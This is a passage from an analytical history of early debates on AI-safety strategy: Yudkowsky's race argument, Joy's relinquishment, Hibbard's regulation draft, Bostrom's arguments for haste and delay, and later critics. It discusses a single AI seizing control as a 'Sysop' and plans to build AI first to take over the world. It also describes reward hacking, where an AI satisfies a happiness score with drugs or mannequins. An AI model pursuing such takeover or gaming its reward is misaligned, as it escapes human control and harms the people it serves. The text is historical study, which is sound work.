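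These are serious problems for any regulator, but they don't show that regulation would make things worse overall. Yudkowsky conceded that a review board could do some good without understanding Friendliness better than the average researcher, as long as it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects. But he weighed that benefit against the disruption the board would cause everywhere else, and he preferred to trust the process by which the smartest researchers end up with the most advanced projects.

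That trust fits badly with the rest of his case. If people who can handle Friendliness will run the leading projects, there is less reason to fear that a careless project will win, and less need for the institute to race. But a review board would be more useful if careless people may well be ahead. He could reply that the leaders were likely to be good at the time but would get worse as computers improved. Regulation would then become more useful with time, and he did not consider preparing for that. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, criticized his neglect of the political process as a fundamental error.

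Yudkowsky firmly rejected relinquishment, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed the year before. Joy had written that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. A society can keep cloning rare even if somebody does it somewhere, but he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" because relinquishing them would require stopping every party in the world from developing them even once. The United States and most other countries might agree to a ban, but computers would keep improving. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of a hacker in a basement. He wanted to see a trial run with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe in a worldwide retreat from computing.

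The Extropians had already discussed the nuclear comparison. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted his own maxim that trying to suppress a dangerous technology "only inflicts more damage", and wondered whether to make it a principle of the movement. Another member of the list called this defeatist and replied that suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, without which "we probably wouldn't be here right now". Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have not eliminated them, but have kept down the number of countries that own them. That would matter a lot if the danger grows with the number of competitors, as Yudkowsky said it would for AI.

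Since a single AI could be enough, a partly successful ban would only delay the technology. Yudkowsky described the trade-off fairly when he said that relinquishment makes sense if a delay of a few years is worth having a group that defies the ban develop the technology first. He was sure it wasn't, partly because he thought that Friendliness would not get easier in those years and that a ban would stop academics from sharing ideas about it. Someone who expected better safety research in the extra years could accept his description and still conclude that the delay was worth it.

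He also argued that people who learn of a threat would rather run from it than make a ten-degree change of course, so supporters of a ban would not plan for its failure. He thought they probably would not notice, and were unlikely to care, if their efforts ended up favouring unfriendly AI. This may describe some of them, but it is irrelevant to whether a ban could work. He had also opposed suppression since 1999, before he had a theory of Friendly AI that a ban could disrupt.

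### Selective support

Yudkowsky's alternative was selective support, which means choosing a technology you like and trying to speed it up. He argued that this has a practical advantage over bans and regulations because every extra person or dollar behind a favoured project helps a little immediately, while a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough power to pass and enforce it.

The institute acted on this argument by launching a Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt friendly goals, and spreading the theory as widely as it could. Only its own project required anyone to build AI faster. The other two efforts could have made AI safer without bringing it closer, and would have been worth doing even if the race argument was wrong.

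Supporters of the project want to accelerate safe AI in particular, but it is doubtful that funding it is so selective. Yudkowsky estimates that at least ten elevenths of the work on a Friendly AI is work that any AI would need. Unless the team keeps that work secret, careless rivals can use it and leave out the work specific to Friendly AI. Most of the money therefore pays for progress that could lead to safe or unsafe AI, depending on the goals someone chooses.

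In 2001 this was a theoretical worry because the institute had written no code, which its critics held against it. After Wired News published a profile of Yudkowsky, McCullagh (2001), *Making HAL Your Pal*, Eugen Leitl sided on the Extropians list with an anonymous critic who had dismissed the work as worthless speculation and wanted to hear from Yudkowsky when he had running code. Adrian Tymes agreed, and added that he had offered to help build part of the system and been told to wait. In McCullagh and Yudkowsky (2001), *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky protested that the institute begged people for the money to start writing code, and they got angry with it for not having any. Someone who only wanted to study how to make AI safe would have faced the same demand to prove their ideas by building an AI.

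In the same message he predicted a good chance that the government would interfere and "mess up the Singularity". He was doing what he thought offered the greatest chance of success, without necessarily expecting to succeed. This was a more hopeful version of the 20% option in his own example.

### Friendly AI advocates and plain accelerationists

The best-documented plain accelerationist of the period is Yudkowsky himself, seventeen months earlier, when he published the *Plan*. Set side by side, the two documents recommend the following:

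| Question | Plain accelerationist (the *Plan*, 2000) | Friendly AI advocate (*Creating Friendly AI*, 2001) |
|---|---|---|
| When should AI arrive? | As soon as possible | Soon after computers make it feasible |
| AI or nanotechnology first? | AI | AI |
| Should governments regulate AI? | No; fight the rules or evade them | No; use informal pressure instead |
| Should the world give AI up? | No | No |
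| Should computing slow down? | No | Not relative to other technologies |
| How should one treat other AI projects? | Give them the design and encourage an industry | Persuade them to adopt friendly goals |
| Who settles the AI's goals? | The AI | The programmers at first, then an AI that can correct their mistakes |
| What if a takeoff comes early? | Let it happen | Pause, but not for long |

The two positions lead to almost the same answers on policy questions, though for different reasons. The 2001 theory implies that faster computers help careless builders, but Yudkowsky still argued against slowing progress in computing power, because that might let nanotechnology get ahead of AI.

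The accelerationist and the Friendly AI advocate differ mainly in how they would run the project. An accelerationist who skipped the goals, the tests and the pause would be taking a risk that the advocate considered close to suicidal. But the advocate expected all the goals and their safeguards to add no more than about a tenth to the programming, which would hardly change the timetable. If they had required as much work as the rest of the project, or several times as much, the advocate would have had to choose between safety and winning, and the two plans would have looked much less alike.

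They could also disagree about power, because libertarian enthusiasts wanted nobody in charge and Yudkowsky was prepared to have someone win. In September 1999 he had written that if Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, succeeded, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" before a worse group got the technology. His reply quoted a fellow Extropian who said that such "control freaks" scared him more than anything else about the future. By 2001 Yudkowsky intended the winner to be an AI. He thought it would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that lets people do as they like but stops them from harming one another. He insisted that the AI would have to decide for itself whether to take this role. The idea still required one system powerful enough to stop all the others, which an enthusiast for open competition had good reason to dislike.

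The resemblance was more noticeable to outsiders. In the comments on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a Fight Aging! post about a 2006 conference, a reader told a supporter of the institute that, for people who dreaded the Singularity, they spent a tremendous amount of energy on accelerating it. The reader summarised the race argument correctly but thought the odds of hastening or postponing were "at best" indeterminate. That was a fair judgement of the 2001 case, since Yudkowsky had measured none of the quantities it depends on.

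McGinnis (2010), a law professor whose essay *Accelerating AI* cites *Creating Friendly AI*, supported a similar policy even though he thought the dread of uncontrollable machines was overblown. He opposed bans and heavy regulation because he thought they would empower the worst nations. He wanted the American government to fund civilian research into friendly AI, hoping that such an AI, if it emerged, might help prevent less friendly ones. Yudkowsky had reached nearly the same recommendations while believing that most ways of building smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. By 2011 the Singularity Institute's stated mission was to ensure "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and it no longer mentioned making that creation happen sooner.

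## 2000–2003: Calls for a ban, for regulation, and for careful haste

Other people who took the dangers of AI seriously in these years reached different conclusions. Bill Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous technologies, and Bill Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI. Nick Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, but mainly as protection against other inventions.

### Joy and relinquishment

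Joy was an unlikely opponent of new technology. He had led the design of an influential version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and become its chief scientist. *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in its April 2000 issue. Markoff (2000), who interviewed him about it, noted that warnings about new technology usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

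Joy was afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He expected computers to become a million times more powerful by 2030, and thought superintelligent machines might compete with people for resources. All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves, so an accident or attack might keep spreading. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large plant, but for these technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He expected the technologies to be harder to control because companies, rather than armies, were doing most of the work.

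He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant giving up the most dangerous inventions and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons. He also pointed to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He thought those had started about fifteen years too late, and he wanted discussion of the new technologies to begin before anyone was competing to build them. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes his warning about arms races: "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it."

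Joy and Yudkowsky both feared a race, but Yudkowsky took it as given and asked who should win, while Joy thought there was still time to prevent it. Joy's view was reasonable in 2000, when almost nobody was trying to build a superintelligence and the few who were had very little money.

The biological weapons precedent supports his case less well than it seems. The United States could give up biological weapons alone because it kept its nuclear weapons and no company was hoping to sell biological ones to the public. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built a very large programme. A country that cheats on such a treaty gains a weapon it may never use, but if a hard takeoff is likely, a country that cheats on an AI ban could decide everybody's future.

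The danger, as Joy described it, also made his remedy harder to enforce, because inspectors have nothing to count if knowledge is all anyone needs. He proposed that scientists adopt strict codes of ethics, but he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. Dixon observed that Joy offered few other practical measures. Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject and called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

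Joy was wrong that knowledge alone would be enough to build advanced AI, and the truth would have helped his argument for a ban. The leading systems of the 2020s needed chips that very few factories can make, housed in enormous data centres that inspectors can find.

### Hibbard and the owners of the machines

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could ban AI but disagreed about who would control it. In his critique of 9 May 2003, Hibbard accepted that the breakthroughs would come from individual researchers, many of whom would want their AI to serve everyone. But he argued that wealthy organisations would then get hold of the ideas. The researchers might publish them, sell them or already work for such an organisation, or a government might seize their work, as the American government had done with cryptography research in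 the 1970s.

He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers", not the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. The owners of the large machines would choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He concluded that only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everybody's interests, through laws and an agency that monitored AI development. He compared such laws to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

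If Hibbard was right, a careful team could be the first to work out how to build AI and still have no influence over the first powerful AI's goals.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that "The problem is people doing it by accident." He thought there was nothing to fight over, and that people who fought over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that fairly represented humanity, including the capacity to improve morally, while anyone who didn't would get an AI that did something they never intended.

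The second half of this reply is strong, because a company that can't control its AI can't make it serve the company. In the first half, Yudkowsky confused being able to do something with wanting to. He found it hard to believe that anyone who mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but he gave no evidence that technical skill makes people generous. Bostrom, who shared his fear of accidents, also listed the risk that a superintelligence's creators would build it to serve only a select group.

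Yudkowsky also said that Hibbard had a different kind of AI in mind, one that enters society gradually, is about equally available to everyone and has morals that an official can inspect. He conceded that ordinary politics might be enough for such machines, but he was worried about seed AI and hard takeoffs. Hibbard answered that he had never called safe AI easy. He wrote that officials already regulated the design of nuclear power stations and that AI without democratic regulation was certain to be unsafe.

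### Prohibit, allow or regulate

On 26 May, Hibbard set out the choices for public policy: prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it with regulation.

He rejected a ban, the position he attributed to Joy, because people would want the benefits of AI and because nobody could stop outlaw projects without stopping technological progress worldwide. He thought that leaving AI unregulated, as the institute and most of its mailing list wanted, was politically impossible. He expected voters to reject unregulated AI, as they would unregulated nuclear power, once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. He also put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe "close to 1.0". He therefore favored regulation, which he called the best of the bad alternatives.

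His near-certainty that unregulated AI would end in disaster makes nearly any other option look better, as the 90% risk did in Yudkowsky's example of a failed ban. Neither man had a way to measure these risks.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, suggested that the real disagreement was about the speed of the takeoff. Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if the Singularity arrived too fast for governments to react. He expected real machine intelligence to be decades away, with further years or decades before the Singularity, because a machine would have to learn from experience as people do. He therefore opposed regulating the AI research of 2003, which he thought was nowhere near dangerous. Events have fit his timetable better than a takeoff of days or hours. AI systems became widely useful about twenty years later and have improved over years, which has given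 voters and governments time to respond.

Yudkowsky had objected to slowing AI down because honest projects would obey the rules and lose to dishonest ones. Hibbard replied that outlaw projects would lose time too, because they would have to hide their computers, experts and network traffic. He expected large companies to cooperate as long as the government enforced the rules aggressively, and he thought the government might start its own project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He argued that no group in hiding could compete with a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion.

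This is a good answer to the objection as long as one government controls the whole field. It is also a version of the race argument, with an elected government as the careful team. Hibbard called the possibility of unregulated AI in other countries "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would learn to work together and that dictatorships would go on disappearing, but the spread of democracy stalled within a few years.

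### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no one who proposed regulating AI had met this challenge. Hibbard posted a draft on 29 May, warning that he had no experience of law or politics.

The rule would apply to any machine that learns and can perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, his guess at the threshold below which a machine could not be far more intelligent than humans. Such a machine could have only one initial goal, human happiness. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever raised that program's score.

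Hibbard described a strict way to enforce the rule and a looser one:

- Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the threshold, apart from harmless applications that inspectors had approved. Powerful chips would detect when someone had connected them in a large cluster, and would stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI experts, and treaties would set up international inspections like those for nuclear material.
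- Under the looser version, private projects could also get a licence, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that their AI followed the rule.

The threshold would not have affected anyone in 2003. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in facilities like one that performed 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and that facility was 25 times too slow for the rule to apply. By the 2020s a single high-end AI chip could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, so regulators would have had to keep revising the number. Hibbard foresaw a related problem, that someone might reach human-level intelligence with far less computing power than the law assumed.

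Yudkowsky attacked the goal in a passage that Hibbard quoted the next day, writing that an AI could satisfy it by drugging people, or by filling space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace the humans. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn that human happiness depends on family, food, freedom and meaningful work. As an analogy, he said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

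Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. An AI could know that a mannequin is not a happy person and still make mannequins, because the rule rewards it for a high score from the recogniser. Hibbard assumed that a machine that understands what people value will also want it, much as Yudkowsky had in 1998. Researchers have since seen many systems learn to exploit flaws in how their trainers score them.

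But the mannequin objection applies only to Hibbard's goal. His proposal was enforceable, as the challenge required, but not safe. The controls on chips and large computers would work just as well with a better goal, or with a rule that nobody may build such a machine until someone has found one. Hibbard had noticed that chips are everywhere but come from few factories, which is still one of the main reasons to think a government could enforce limits on AI.

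### Congress or the institute

The exchange also became an argument about democracy. On 21 May Samantha Atkins, a list member but not one of the institute's founders, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map, and did not deserve Hibbard's faith in them. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and he saw Hibbard's draft as an example of the fatal mistakes that democracies would make.

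Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. He later added a note to his critique comparing the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while having contempt for ordinary people.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky doubted that voters could solve a technical problem, while Hibbard doubted that anyone would look after the public's interests unless the public could force them to. Both doubts are reasonable, though a government can hire engineers to work on the technical problem. But Yudkowsky's complaint about Congress also applies to a small private team, which voters can't remove and which is just as dangerous if it can't see how little it knows.

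Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, described what he took to be the institute's real plan. If political action was useless, the only path to Friendly AI was for the institute to build AI before anybody else. He found it hard to imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the American Defense Department and the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee whose work the government tried to keep secret after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

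The following May, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would get anyone to use its design. In 2001 Yudkowsky could have answered that he would persuade the other projects. By his 2003 reply he saw "little or no hope" for builders who were only vaguely interested, and no chance of forcing Friendliness on anyone who opposed it. With regulation ruled out and persuasion unlikely to work, his main remaining option was to build AI first.

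Hibbard was mostly right about who would own the largest systems. By 2026 the most capable AI ran in data centres that cost billions of dollars, nearly all owned by large companies. Researchers' ideas did reach those companies and often started there. Google employees, for example, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. Hibbard also predicted that the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. More than a billion people now use AI, some of them for companionship.

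Hibbard was less accurate about which organisations would lead. Google became one of the leaders and Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's growth, but IBM and the Japanese government fell well behind. The leading developers in 2026 are private companies, though the American government has begun to control some of their releases. Hibbard also didn't foresee that small groups of researchers who feared careless AI would raise billions of dollars and become wealthy organisations themselves. As he expected, companies now decide how their models should behave, but they can't yet make the models behave that way reliably, the problem Yudkowsky had raised.

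### Bostrom and the order of inventions

Bostrom belonged to the same circle. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he thanked Joy and Brian Atkins for their help and cited an early version of *Creating Friendly AI*. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential, and thought it would be misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%.

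Like Yudkowsky, he doubted that a ban could prevent every breach, and he thought a single breach could be fatal if it involved a self-copying nanobot. He accepted that imperfect rules might be good enough for lesser dangers, such as ozone-destroying chemicals.

Governments and researchers can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and therefore the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many countries could attack.

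Yudkowsky's selective support covers only the second half of this policy. Bostrom also wanted to slow things down, and was willing to go much further than Hibbard to do it. He imagined a laboratory that has just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, at a time when destructive nanobots are much easier to make than defences. In his scenario, most countries agree to regulation and monitoring. If others refused and persuasion failed, he thought it would be right to threaten them with force and, in the extreme case, to attack first. He made this argument only for nanotechnology, but it would seem to apply to a reckless AI project too.

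He recommended the opposite for superintelligence. He wanted it developed before nanotechnology, for nearly the same reason Yudkowsky had given in 2001, and added that superintelligence could shorten the period between the first destructive nanobots and an adequate defence. He allowed a possible exception if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, because nanotechnology would be a great help with that.

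But superintelligence is both dangerous and protective, so the principle alone isn't enough to decide whether to speed it up. One response is to divide AI into parts. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work people can do), Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute recommended speeding up research on AI safety and slowing down research on what AI can do. This is also differential technological development, but it leads to the opposite advice about when powerful AI should arrive.

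### "With great care, as soon as possible"

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the shortest version of the argument for haste. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble anyway. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both in turn, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can deal with nanotechnology. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

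This argument would apply even if only one team in the world could build a superintelligence, and that team were very careful. In this respect it is closer to Yudkowsky's *Plan* of 2000 than to the race argument, which involves a careless rival.

The argument works if the risk from superintelligence is the same in either order. But great care takes time, and Bostrom didn't say how much care to give up for an earlier date. Let *a* be the risk of disaster from a superintelligence that its builders did not rush, and *n* the risk from nanotechnology if it comes first. Suppose that rushing to beat nanotechnology adds *e* to the risk from superintelligence, and that a good superintelligence removes the risk from nanotechnology completely. Coming first is then the safer choice only if:

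*e* < *n*(1 − *a*)

If superintelligence carries a 30% risk and nanotechnology a 10% risk (both figures are invented), haste is worthwhile as long as it adds less than seven percentage points of risk. If nanotechnology carries only a 2% risk, the limit falls to 1.4 points.

### How long a delay is worth

In the same year, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, set out what seemed an even stronger case for speed, then rejected it. He estimated that if humanity could settle our local supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each of its roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

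Bostrom argued that such a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, whereas extinction would lose everything. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The figure follows from assuming that the stars remain useful for a billion years and that each year is worth the same. Ten million years is then 1% of the total, so losing them is about as bad as a one-percentage-point risk of losing everything. The comparison depends only on the length of the future, because the enormous population figures multiply both sides equally.

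The same philosopher wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and would accept ten million years of delay to cut the total risk by one percentage point. The two papers are consistent because the delay has to reduce total risk, and a team that waits to make its AI safer also leaves everyone exposed to nanotechnology, war and disease for longer. The argument in *Ethical Issues* depends on those dangers being large.

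The table combines the two arguments, using invented figures to show how the answer changes. It assumes that a superintelligence built today would have a 70% chance of going well, that waiting would raise this to 71%, and that a good superintelligence would end all the other dangers.

| Yearly risk of extinction from other dangers | Longest delay worth accepting for one more point of AI safety |
|---|---|
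| None | About 14 million years |
| 0.01% | About 140 years |
| 0.1% | About 14 years |
| 1% | About 17 months |

Even a very small yearly risk reduces the acceptable delay from millions of years to a human timescale. Someone who expects nanotechnological war within a decade should therefore hurry, while someone who thinks the other dangers are small should give safety research several decades if it needs them. Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, which explains why he was in a hurry in 2003. The advanced nanotechnology he feared has still not arrived, so that part of his case for haste was much weaker than he thought.

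Bostrom's preference for safety also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. He considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who are alive now or will be born anyway. That person would see extinction as a terrible loss for the living, but would also want today's people to survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, which might include a life without ageing. Bostrom thought such a person should put more emphasis on speed, and weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying at once.

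Bostrom gave no figure for this case, but we can make a rough estimate. About 55 million of the world's six billion people, or 0.9%, were dying each year. If all that counts is how many people already alive reach that future, and the chance of success is again 70%, raising that chance by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about a year and a half, even if there are no other dangers. Max More's argument that people die because of delay is much stronger on this view than on the one that led Bostrom to his figure of ten million years.

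## 2002–2008: Yudkowsky turns against his own argument for speed

In late 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone, himself included, if he had managed to build them. He described this in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September 2008. He was writing almost six years later and presenting his mistakes as a lesson for others, so he may have tidied up the story. But it fits how he behaved in between. In his 2003 reply to Hibbard he already saw little hope for builders who were only vaguely interested in Friendliness, and by 2004 the institute had a policy against starting its AI too soon.

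### No grading on a curve

In the race argument, a careful team only has to be better than the team that would otherwise win. Yudkowsky recalled making careful arguments of this kind for going ahead at full speed, including reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake. In 2002 he decided that the comparison had misled him. He realised, he wrote, that he was "not being graded on a curve". Even the best available team may not know enough to make its AI safe, in which case everyone dies just as if the worst team had won.

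In the formula for joining a race, *p*(*s* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* − *c′*), Yudkowsky had revised *s*, the chance that the careful team's AI is safe. If *s* is 50% and the rivals' chance *c* is 10%, winning is worth a great deal. If both are practically zero, winning gains nothing, and a team that hurries can only bring the disaster forward. He had stopped believing the race argument's premise that a careful team could make its own AI safe with a manageable amount of extra work, though he hadn't refuted the argument's logic. In 2001 he had expected friendly goals to take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. By 2008 he was telling critics that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI".

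Yudkowsky also adopted a stricter rule: not to proceed until he knew it was safe. The formula doesn't always support this rule. If a rival is about to launch an AI with a 1% chance of going well, a team whose own AI has a 10% chance should launch first. His reason for the stricter rule was partly psychological. He thought AI researchers could easily imagine reading about a competitor's success in the newspapers but did not really believe that their own mistake could kill six billion people, so they would overrate the danger of delay. He thought he had been no better. He had avoided admitting that he wasn't ready to write code, partly because people in the field gave so little credit to anyone who said so.

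Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether a human being could be 100% certain that an AI was safe. He answered that he wasn't asking for certainty. He wanted a precise definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI would meet that definition when it started, assuming its chips worked properly. He also wanted a theory of what the AI would have to prove before it changed its own code. He could imagine surviving an attempt that met these requirements, but not one that fell short of them.

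The demand for proof makes more sense for a machine that rewrites itself many times. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) imagined an AI making a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophic error. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, they would survive all the changes only about 37% of the time. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing could hardly establish a figure that low. No developer has come close to this standard of proof for any leading system of the 2020s, which learn their behaviour from data and don't have goals that anyone wrote down.

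### Legg, Nesov and Shulman

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg expected anyone who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design to miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on this order probably wouldn't be the first to build one.

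Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were really one, because Friendliness rules out large classes of AI design from the start. He wrote that a person has to forget "rivals and the ticking clock" to see what the problem requires, and that if there isn't enough time, "Too bad." This is good advice for somebody trying to solve a hard problem, but it doesn't answer Legg, who was asking what happens to everyone if someone else builds an AI before the problem is solved.

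Legg again argued that the work of Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to affect the future, because the group was one small team among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods. Most AI researchers Legg talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

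Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that arriving first was pointless without a better outcome to offer. He thought a team should launch if it knew that its design had even a 1% chance of working and that disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely. But he doubted that a team would often be in that position, because anyone who understood the problem well enough to justify the 1% could probably justify 99% with more work. Without that understanding, he thought, last-minute safety measures would achieve nothing.

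Yudkowsky compared building Friendly AI to guessing a secret key of 150 bits. Someone who knows the first 100 bits has about one chance in a quadrillion of guessing the rest. Knowing ten more bits improves the odds roughly a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, which is still hopeless. If Friendliness is like this, partial safety work is wasted, and it is almost impossible to build the machine Legg described, which would probably but not certainly kill us. If safety instead improves gradually with effort, Legg is right that rough precautions in the leading project could save a lot of lives.

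Nesov and Yudkowsky argued mainly that human values are complicated and that an AI which leaves part of them out may destroy the rest, but they had no measurements to support this. Another commenter, homunq, expected people to build a series of slightly smarter machines and learn from each one, so that we would "stub our toe many times" before anything fatal happened. That is closer to how AI has developed since. Companies have gradually made their models behave better, using methods well short of proof, and have learned from many small failures. But people can still correct these systems. Nesov was talking about an AI that nobody could stop, and nobody has tested his claim on one.

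Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the institute, took a position between the two. He considered a team that cuts precautions because its rival is even more reckless, reasoning that the better chance of winning outweighs the worse result if it wins. He wrote that this reasoning "is not wrong", but "it goes wrong when it is used in a biased fashion".

Even a small bias can lead a team to make a good outcome less likely, as some invented figures show. In the earlier example, the team has a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of building safely, and its rivals' AI would go well 10% of the time, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 18%. By skipping some tests, the team can raise its chance of winning to 30%. It believes this will lower the safety of its AI only to 40%, which would raise the overall chance to 19%, so it skips them. If the tests mattered more than the team thought and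 the true figure is 25%, the overall chance falls to 14.5%. Skipping the tests also makes it harder for the team to know which figure is right.

Shulman's view seems the best of the three for judging actual projects, since it allows for a real emergency without treating every competitor as one. It also explains Yudkowsky's change of mind better than his own talk of absolute standards does, because his earlier argument was valid but relied on a very generous estimate of himself.

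A commenter called Yvain asked how much research was enough. He reasoned that a team that knew more about safety than its rivals should keep studying until the last moment at which it could still beat them. Since Yudkowsky had no plans to stop studying, Yvain supposed that he must have a lot of contempt for his competitors. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He thought that nobody cleverer than he had been in 2000 would still charge ahead, though he admitted he was generalising from one case. Anyone cleverer would see the danger and stop, and anyone less clever would waste years on methods that didn't work. So he was still relying on an optimistic forecast about his rivals.

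In a later comment, William_Quixote pointed out two gaps in it. Intelligent people may be more willing to take risks with other people's lives, as he thought oil company executives were. They may also work for institutions that press them to act against their own judgement. Both objections have held up, since several people who went on to lead major AI companies knew these warnings and did not stop.

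### The plan to be first survives

Yudkowsky no longer wanted to rush to switch on an unfinished AI, but he still intended to finish before anyone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined the institute raising the money, finding the people, solving the technical problems and setting a superintelligence in motion, "all before anyone else throws something together". As in 2001, he thought time was limited, because faster computers helped only careless developers. Unless something changed, he expected the Earth to end up as a mass of tiny smiley faces, though nobody knew when.

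The essay is mainly about what the AI should want. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. This was partly meant to give people less reason to fight over who built it. A team that planned to install its own values would give everyone else a motive to race against it. If two teams both planned to ask all of humanity, they might not care which of them won, though he admitted he didn't know whether they would really have nothing to fight over. As far as he knew, his own project was the only one in the world with enough moral caution to be a candidate.

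Yudkowsky forbade the programmers to steer the AI once it was running, but they could also switch it off until the last decision. If they switched it off, he wrote, humanity would be "no worse off than before". By his own account, though, humanity before that point was waiting for somebody else's AI to kill it. He recognized this problem. If the first design gave a bad result, he would let the team try perhaps two others, and even after that, he thought, it might be better to keep going than to "give up and let humanity perish". The pressure to launch was weaker than in 2001, but it would return when the team most needed to be patient.

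He set out his strategy more systematically in a chapter for an Oxford University Press book. Yudkowsky (2008) called it *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It replaced his earlier work as the standard introduction to the subject, and when Yudkowsky released a draft he asked that any links to *Creating Friendly AI* should point to it instead. He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

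| Kind of strategy | Who has to cooperate | Example | His view of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One team with enough talent and money | Speeding up a technology one wants | Usually the most plausible |
| Majoritarian | Most people, voters or countries | Slowing down a dangerous technology | Sometimes workable, given decades |
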